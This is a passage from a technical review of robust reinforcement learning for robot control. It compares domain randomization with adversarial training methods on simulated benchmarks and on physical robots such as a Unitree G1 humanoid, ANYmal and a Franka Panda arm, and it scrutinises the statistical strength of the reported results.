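In the sweeps of the walker's physics described earlier, the researchers counted values outside 0.8 to 1.2 times nominal as out of distribution. Over five training runs, RAPO nearly matched ordinary PPO inside that band and kept higher returns outside it than PPO, randomization, EPOpt or Pinto's adversary. Randomization slowed the decline in returns, EPOpt produced cautious policies, and Pinto's method was unstable. Removing either the reweighting or the adversary from RAPO weakened the result, and removing both caused the steepest drop.

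In a harder task, a quadrotor carries a load on a flexible cable along a set path. Training used loads up to 0.25 kg and cables up to 0.5 metres. The out-of-distribution test used loads of 0.5 kg and cables of 1 metre, with random forces and torques up to twice as large.

| Method | Error in training range (cm) | Error out of distribution (cm) | Crashes out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 | 18.2 | 40% |
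| Domain randomization | 7.8 | 14.6 | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 | 13.9 | 16% |
| Pinto-style adversary | 8.4 | 15.2 | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 | 9.4 | 0% |

RAPO's lead is large, and the error column may understate it because its averages exclude episodes that ended in a crash. Randomization did better than the Pinto-style adversary in every column. The paper reports crash rates over 20 episodes, but 12% and 16% of 20 are not whole numbers, so the total was probably higher, perhaps 20 for each of several runs. If the total was 100 episodes, the difference between 12% and 25% is unlikely to be chance.

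"Out of distribution" here means more extreme values of the listed parameters. The results show that a policy can still be robust when the designer lists the right parameters but sets their ranges too narrow. They leave open what happens when the designer omits a parameter.

### RRLS and Robust-Gymnasium

These studies each used their own tasks and baselines, and two benchmarks were meant to standardize the comparison. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) provides six simulated robots, each with sets of one, two and three listed parameters modelled on Tanabe's, plus the forces from Pinto's experiments. It implements only methods that can sample from the whole set during training. Zouitine and colleagues argue that methods confined to the nominal environment perform worse because they never experience the other dynamics. Restricting the benchmark in this way excludes the case Stanton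 and colleagues designed their adversary for, in which nobody can simulate the shift. Zouitine and colleagues also class Stanton's method with attacks on sensor readings, although Stanton's disturbance changes the state itself.

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covers more than sixty tasks and disturbs observations, actions, rewards and dynamics. Its robust baselines include neither a force adversary nor domain randomization, so the results don't show which works better. Its dynamics tests don't measure robustness to held-out shifts either, because the disturbance is present during both training and testing. One finding favours training on listed shifts, since ordinary algorithms lost more performance when random noise in the half-cheetah's observations or actions appeared only after training than when it was also present during training. Schott and colleagues describe both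 benchmarks as still young, with few users.

### RobustRLlib

The broadest comparison so far is RobustRLlib, which Chen and colleagues released in October 2026. It tests 17 robust methods and six ordinary ones under 273 configurations of disturbances. The main test uses 220 configurations, another 44 isolate one source of change at a time on the hopper, and nine examine combined shifts. Except on the more advanced robot tasks, each method had five training runs and 20 test episodes per configuration. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches a reference such as a random policy and 100 matches a good policy.

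The main test compares 14 of the robust methods with the six ordinary ones at four levels of shift severity. For the hopper, half-cheetah and walker, the mildest level changes gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10%, and the harshest by 40%. Robust methods led ordinary ones by 10.3 points at the mildest level and by 5.1 at the harshest. Both groups scored lower as the shifts grew.

These averages mix two kinds of learning. Six of the 14 robust methods practise in a simulator and the other eight learn from fixed recordings, while only two of the six ordinary methods practise in a simulator. Part of the 10.3 points could therefore come from the composition of the groups. A fairer comparison subtracts the score of the ordinary algorithm on which each robust method builds:

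| Family | Gain over own base algorithm | 95% interval | Methods compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, changed physics or forces | +6.6 | 3.8 to 9.6 | 2 |
| Online, changed observations or learning rule | +5.5 | 2.8 to 8.3 | 3 |
| Offline, changed learning rule | +3.8 | 0.8 to 6.4 | 1 |
| Offline, generated futures | +2.5 | −0.3 to 4.9 | 3 |
| Offline, changed data | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.1 | 1 |

The gain of 6.6 points is an average over a family that contains both Pinto's force adversary and domain randomization, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of a general adversary. The two methods averaged are almost certainly Pinto's adversary on PPO and randomization on soft actor-critic, and their gains must add up to 13.2 points. The adversary would have gained 3.2 points if randomization gained 10, and nothing if randomization gained 13.2. Chen and colleagues plot the methods' separate scores but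 tabulate none for the force adversary, so the size of its contribution remains unclear.

Training on listed shifts also had an advantage in the locomotion part of the main test. Randomization varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by up to 10% during training, and the test varied the same three quantities. The mildest test level was at the edge of the training range, and the harsher levels were outside it. The force adversary instead applied pushes of up to 5 newtons to the feet, and also to the half-cheetah's torso. Its training included no information about which parameters would change in the test.

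### Which method leads on which shift

The 44 single-source configurations, half for online methods and half for offline ones, give a more varied test. Those for the hopper's dynamics include motors at 80% strength, motors that fade or fluctuate during the episode, 60-newton shoves on the torso, and random noise in the motion. Among the online methods, the force adversary did not lead under any of the four kinds of shift. Domain randomization on soft actor-critic led under changed dynamics and under delays in carrying out actions, while ATLA-SA, trained against an adversary that falsifies the sensor readings, led under changed observations and changed actions.

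The delay result is the most interesting because delay was not on the randomization list. Training on three listed parameters apparently prepared the hopper for a fourth kind of change, much as Peng's robot arm coped with a packet of chips stuck to its puck. If so, one disturbance can stand in for another even without an adversary. However, the base algorithm could explain the lead, since methods that reuse old experience, such as soft actor-critic, generally scored higher on locomotion than methods like PPO.

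ATLA-SA's lead might also be due more to its policy's memory or longer training than to the choice of adversary. The policy has a memory of the last 100 steps, from which it can infer a lasting disturbance, and it trained for about five million steps, compared with two million for the force adversary.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the shift a method is meant to address does not reliably predict where it performs best. One example is ATLA-SA, whose adversary falsifies observations and never changes the actions. However, families of methods designed for changed dynamics did lead on changed dynamics in the main test. A designer choosing a method for a robot on a slippery floor can still use the intended shift as a rough guide, but should test the method on that robot.

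RobustRLlib leaves out the adversaries of Stanton, Tessler and Vinitsky, as well as EPOpt, M2TD3 and RAPO, so its evidence about general adversaries comes only from Pinto's method. The researchers also had to make some adjustments to that method by hand. For a maze and a car-racing game, they first trained the policy without the adversary, then had the adversary apply no force with a probability between 0.25 and 0.5. They also chose where the adversary attacked each robot.

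### Are dynamics the shift that matters?

A method that protects against changed dynamics is useful only if changed dynamics cause the failures. In the combined tests mentioned earlier, changed dynamics did the most damage on both tasks. The hopper tests varied friction, mass and motor strength, and added a 119-newton shove, noisy torques and a delay of one or two steps. The tests on the other task, an arm pushing an object, varied the masses, damping, motors, sensor noise and timing, and moved the goal by 25 centimetres. After dynamics, delay did the most damage on the hopper, lowering the score by about two thirds, and the moved goal did the most on the arm, lowering the score by a quarter.

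Such rankings depend on how severe each change is. The combined test on the arm used 0.03 to 32 times the default mass and 0.02 to 1,800 times the default damping. On a logarithmic scale, these ranges are 2.5 times as wide as those Peng and colleagues trained on. Changes that large are very likely to dominate.

The two robust methods that fell below half of their nominal scores in these tests were ATLA-SA and RORL, an offline method. Neither uses a force adversary or randomized dynamics, so the results show how hard combined shifts are but not whether training on listed shifts or against an adversary works better for them.

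The hopper's sensitivity to delay matters for both kinds of training. If a command arrives one step late, the motor executes the previous action instead of the current one. An action adversary could produce the same effect if the difference between the two actions is within its budget. With Tessler's noisy version and α = 0.1, the adversary can move a command near zero by at most a tenth of full torque. Delay would exceed that limit in a hopper that changes its torques sharply from one step to the next. A designer who thinks to list delay as a shift can simulate it with a short buffer.

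Chen and colleagues simulated more realistic robots, for which dynamics were only part of the problem. They used a Unitree G1 humanoid and an arm opening a drawer, with three training runs per method. All five methods built on PPO, so differences in the results did not come from the base algorithm, but none used a force adversary. The two policies with the highest returns on the humanoid stayed up for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of the episodes with delayed actions. Policies trained with domain randomization opened the drawer about 99.6% of the time but exceeded the limit on joint strain in every episode. SPiDR also trains on randomized dynamics but penalizes actions whose outcomes differ between simulators. Its policies opened the drawer equally often and stayed within the limit in 84% of episodes.

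The last test used a *vision-language-action* model, a large network that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. The researchers trained it on recorded demonstrations of a two-armed robot inserting a battery into a computer mouse, then applied eight kinds of shift. At the greatest severity tested, the model kept 95% of its performance under changed gravity but only 33% under image blur. Altered brightness changed the pixels about seven times as much as blur did but barely reduced performance, so the size of the image change was a poor predictor of the damage. An adversary that disturbs only the dynamics would not prepare a robot like this for its largest weakness, and neither would a list of shifts unless the designer thought to include blur.

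### When a list wins and when nobody can write one

If the likely shifts are in a few parameters that the simulator already contains, the evidence favours training on a list of them. Randomization beat the Pinto-style adversary on the quadrotor and on nearly all of Tanabe's tasks, and beat Vinitsky's adversary populations on the average held-out score for the hopper and the ant. It also needs no second network and no game that might fail to converge. Random sampling is enough when the ranges are narrow, but over wide ranges a good average can hide disastrous performance at some parameter values, and M2TD3 or a slowed adversary gives more protection with the same list. RAPO's results suggest that a policy can still perform acceptably when the training ranges are somewhat too narrow.

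The half-cheetah experiment in Vinitsky et al. is the main counterexample. The list included the right parameters, but its friction range was so hard to train on that randomization did worse than ordinary training. A designer would notice this failure in simulation and could change the range, as Vinitsky and colleagues did, but would get no such warning if a parameter were missing from the list.

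An experimenter cannot list the shifts to train on when the simulator has no term for the effect, when its parameters are fixed, or when nobody thinks of the change. Stanton and colleagues proposed a general adversary for these cases, but the comparisons rarely test them. Nearly every test shift is a setting that the experimenter could have randomized, so training on listed shifts will tend to score well on a benchmark that allows it.

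A fairer experiment would test policies on shifts deliberately left out of training. One group of policies would train with randomized mass and friction, another with a general adversary, and a third with both, all using the same base algorithm and the same amount of simulation. The researchers would then test all three groups with delayed actions, loose joints and sagging motors. RobustRLlib's delay test comes closest to this. Randomization performed best in that test, but it used a different base algorithm from the adversary's.

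## Tests on physical robots

Unlike a simulated test, a test on a physical robot doesn't let experimenters choose the shift. All the effects that simulators omit or get wrong act at once, by amounts nobody has fully measured. If training against an adversary made a policy cope better with these effects, that would be the most direct evidence available for the argument from enumeration.

Hardware tests provide the weakest statistical evidence. Someone has to pick the robot up after every fall, so experimenters run tens of trials where a simulator would run thousands. If a policy succeeds in 14 of 20 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anything from 46% to 88%. More trials narrow that range, but trials on one robot all test the same gap between simulator and machine. The result also depends on many other design choices, such as the reward, the state estimator and the controller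 that turns commands into torques. Engineers often improve a simulator after watching the robot fail, so the gap is partly foreseen.

Experimenters can add a measured shift, such as a payload, to the unmeasured ones a physical robot already faces. *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes flights of a 31.5-gram quadrotor carrying up to a quarter of its own mass. In some flights the load sat at the end of one arm, and in others it swung from a tether and pulled in constantly changing directions. These flights would be a good test of a general adversary, but the study trained its robust policy on random forces and torques, without an adversary. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) argues that training on random disturbances often takes a lot of data to produce robustness, and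 trains an aircraft's controller with Pinto's alternating algorithm instead.

There are few controlled comparisons on hardware. Of the three studies below that trained legged robots against a learned adversary, only one reports success rates for policies trained with and without the adversary.

### A humanoid on five kinds of ground

In *Keep on Going*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues trained one walking policy with domain randomization and another against a learned adversary, then ran both on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 motorized joints. The random and adversarial disturbances had the same form and limits, so the main difference was whether they were sampled at random or chosen by the adversary.

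An earlier version of the study, *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), describes what the adversary can do. It can add errors to the readings of the robot's own motion, and scale or shift the laser scanner's map of ground height. It can also alter the policy's commands, the joint torques and the joint controllers' gains. It earns reward when the robot falls, tilts, rotates quickly or moves up or down, minus a penalty λ for every step on which it attacks. Because of the penalty, it learns to wait for vulnerable moments, such as the first step onto a staircase. In simulation, an adversary that attacked at every step made the policy so cautious that it could do worse than one trained with randomization once the disturbances stopped.

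The hardware test in *Keep on Going* gave these success rates:

| Ground | Randomization | Learned adversary | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 54% | 90% | 78% |
| Stairs | 47% | 84% | 70% |
| Gravel | 71% | 93% | 76% |
| Sand | 73% | 90% | 63% |
| Grass | 82% | 95% | 72% |

The average rose from 65% to 90%, a relative increase of 38%, which is presumably the source of the 40% improvement reported in the paper's abstract. Gravel, sand and grass are the better test of unspecified shifts because, unlike slopes and stairs, they apparently did not appear in the simulator. The adversary removed about as large a share of the failures on them as on slopes and stairs.

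The number of trials is uncertain. The paper describes five groups of ten trials for each kind of ground, but half of the ten success rates are odd percentages, and 50 trials can only give multiples of 2%. The earlier version reports 20 trials per kind of ground, and its figures are consistent with that. The average success rate was 64% with randomization and 90% with the adversary. With 100 trials each, that difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. On gravel, sand or grass alone, the difference was only three or four successes in 20, which could be chance. The slope was 30 degrees in the first version and 22 in the second, although the success rates are almost the same.

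Zhang, Cao and colleagues also had the robot imitate a long dance. In the later version of their paper, the randomized policy lost its balance after 65 seconds and the adversarially trained one finished all 120 seconds, but one fall is weak evidence of a difference between them. The earlier version gives these times as 26 and 48 seconds. The later figures are exactly 2.5 times the earlier ones, so both versions may describe the same pair of runs, with the time scale corrected.

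Both walking policies trained under the same limits, so this experiment provides stronger evidence that the adversary helped than any other hardware study does. The adversary seems to have replaced randomization instead of adding to it. However, the policy it attacked had already been through one round of training, which may have included randomization. Some of the gain could also come from longer training, unless the other policy received the same amount of extra training.

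It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from robustness to changed dynamics. The randomized policy often tripped on thin ridges where two kinds of ground met, because the height map did not show them. Training against an adversary that corrupts the height map prepares a policy for such errors. Testing a second adversary that could change only torques, gains and commands would show whether disturbing the dynamics is enough to produce the improvement.

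### An adversary added to randomization

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, started with a stronger policy, which a winning team had used to control ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in DARPA's underground robotics contest. Their adversary could push each foot with up to 15 newtons, make the robot misjudge its tilt by up to three degrees and change its steering commands. No disturbance could change by more than a tenth of its maximum in one 0.02-second step.

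They first tried the attack on the real robot using only false tilt readings and commands, since nobody can apply the adversary's forces to a real foot. The robot lost its balance with tilt errors of up to three degrees but stayed up with errors of up to two. The simulator had predicted both results, so the adversary had found a real weakness and not just a flaw in the simulation.

They then trained the policy further in simulation, with a 5% chance of meeting the adversary and random disturbances otherwise. Newly trained adversaries could not topple the robot when it used the improved policy, in simulation or on hardware, even with tilt errors of up to five degrees. The policy followed speed commands about as accurately as before.

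The most relevant test put the original and improved policies on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress. The original quickly lost its balance, while the improved one recovered. The researchers show this in photographs but give no success rates. They also don't compare against a policy given the same additional training with only random disturbances. The adversary exposed the weakness to false tilt readings, but its contribution to the improvement on the slippery and soft surfaces is therefore less certain.

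If it did help there, the protection probably extended beyond the adversary's 15-newton budget. When a robot of about 50 kilograms stands on two feet, each foot carries about 245 newtons, so lowering the friction coefficient by 0.1 removes about 25 newtons of available grip per foot.

This experiment is also not a pure test of a general adversary on the dynamics. Foot forces, false readings and bad commands could not topple the original policy in simulation on their own, but any two of them together could. The researchers also listed the disturbances themselves, choosing them from field experience, and the three-degree limit resembles the largest tilt errors they measured on the real robot. An adversary rewarded only for lowering the policy's reward, as in Pinto's method, learned to spoil a simpler simulated robot's walking without making it fall, so the researchers rewarded the adversary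 for falls instead.

### Demonstrations without a matched baseline

Long, Yu and colleagues (2024) came closer to a general adversary in *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control*. Their adversary applies a force of up to 100 newtons to the trunk of a four-legged robot. They use an H-infinity constraint, similar to that of Zhai and colleagues, to keep training stable. They trained the baseline with random forces that gradually grew to the same maximum.

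All the policies also trained with randomized friction, contact bounciness, motor strength, joint gains and delay. In simulation, where those settings were shared, the full method withstood sudden pushes and newly trained adversaries better. A policy trained against the adversary without the constraint failed immediately on every terrain.

Long and colleagues ran their policy on a Unitree Aliengo, which climbed stairs and slopes while people kicked it and pulled its legs. A smaller Unitree A1 stood on its hind legs while heavy objects hit it. They report no trial counts and did not run the policy trained with random forces on either robot. The only comparison on their project page is with the manufacturer's built-in controller, on a floor covered in grease. That controller differs from their policy in nearly every way, so the demonstration shows that the policy transfers to hardware but not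 how much the adversary contributed.

Such demonstrations are hard to interpret because other methods produce them too. *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026) describes a G1 that kept its balance when pushed and dragged. The robot also squatted on a soft mattress without terrain-specific training, though it would have needed such training to walk there stably.

A robot that withstands a person's shoves in a video can also still have a weakness that few people would find by hand. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a robotics background five minutes each to topple a simulated robot. The volunteers used a joystick to push it with up to 100 newtons along each axis and to interfere with its steering. Only three succeeded, while a learned adversary with similar limits toppled the robot in 1.4 seconds on average. The robot was running a simple policy that had not been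 trained with random pushes.

### Pessimistic training without randomization

The hardware experiment closest to Stanton's proposal is in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and Boedecker, 2022), which trained policies for a Unitree A1 in one unmodified simulator and then ran them on the robot. The method makes the critic's value estimates pessimistic to account for errors in the dynamics parameters, and it uses no learned adversary.

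Suppose changing those parameters by a small vector w changes the value of the next state by g · w, where g is the vector of slopes. If w can point in any direction but has length at most α, the worst choice lowers the value by α times the length of g. The algorithm can subtract this penalty from the critic's target without training an adversary. With the slopes and budget from the earlier example, the penalty is 0.75, the same loss that the adversary caused there.

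For the robot, the parameters described a bell curve around each recorded next state, so moving its centre has the same effect as adding Stanton's δ. But Zhang, Wang and Boedecker calculate the disturbance from the critic's slope, which Stanton and colleagues found less consistent than using a learned linear adversary. They also reshape the permitted set at each step to allow larger changes in the parameters that most affect the value. They set α by raising it until performance in the nominal environment dropped, much as Stanton and colleagues set ε.

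Each policy ran for 50 episodes per task on a real A1 robot. An ordinary soft actor-critic policy that could stand in simulation failed to stand on the robot, while the pessimistic one succeeded. On the walking task, the robot hardly moved its legs under the ordinary policy. Under the pessimistic policy it moved all four and went faster, but still did much worse than in simulation. Neither policy had trained with randomization, so the difference between them can be attributed to the pessimistic training, at least on this robot.

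They also compared the method with domain randomization, again over 50 episodes. The randomized policy trained with a mass between 10 and 14 kilograms, motor strength and friction within 20% of their defaults, and sensor delays of up to 40 milliseconds. The pessimistic policy could replace the randomized policy for standing, but the randomized policy did better at walking.

The walking result probably reflects which conditions were randomized in training. Zhang, Wang and Boedecker attribute much of the gap to noisy and delayed sensor estimates, and the randomized policy had trained with delay. At 33 decisions per second, each step lasts about 30 milliseconds, so a 40-millisecond delay is longer than a full step. Small changes to the next state don't imitate that kind of delay well.

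Randomization also took effort. They report that, in their own experience with walking robots, a wide range for the joint controller's gains prevented learning even in simulation, while a narrow one produced policies that failed on the robot. They suggest combining the two methods, since pessimistic training might allow narrower ranges.

### An adversary that changes objects

Grasping offers a better-counted comparison, but with a different type of adversary. Ren and Majumdar (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation*, introduced DRAGEN, which searches for objects that a robot arm will find hard to pick up. It repeats four steps:

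1. Run the current policy on every training object and record how difficult each one is.
2. Train one network to compress each object's shape into a short list of numbers and rebuild the shape from them, and another to predict the difficulty from those numbers.
3. Change the numbers for some objects until the predicted difficulty rises by a set amount, with a penalty for moving far from the original shape.
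4. Rebuild the altered shapes, add them to the training set and train the policy again.

For example, a mug might end up with a narrower opening. The search starts from 255 synthetic objects, and learning from them keeps the new shapes fairly realistic.

Ren and Majumdar tested policies from three training runs per method on a Franka Panda arm, with one attempt at each of 40 common objects. The DRAGEN policies picked up 97.5%, 97.5% and 95% of the objects. Policies trained on objects assembled at random from simple shapes picked up 90% in all three runs, and those trained on the original objects alone picked up 85%, 85% and 82.5%.

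Repeating the test with separately trained policies makes it less likely that one lucky training run explains the result. But all the policies faced the same 40 objects, so the 120 attempts are not independent, and the difference of eight failures between DRAGEN and random assembly is at most weak evidence that DRAGEN is better. DRAGEN's advantage over the original training set is clearer.

The adversary in DRAGEN changes an object's shape before the grasp begins. It cannot push the arm, weaken its motors or alter the next state during the movement. It also needs a collection of shapes to start from, so the designer must already know that shape is what will vary. DRAGEN's success supports searching for difficult cases within a known kind of variation, which is closer to M2TD3's search over listed parameters than to a general adversary.
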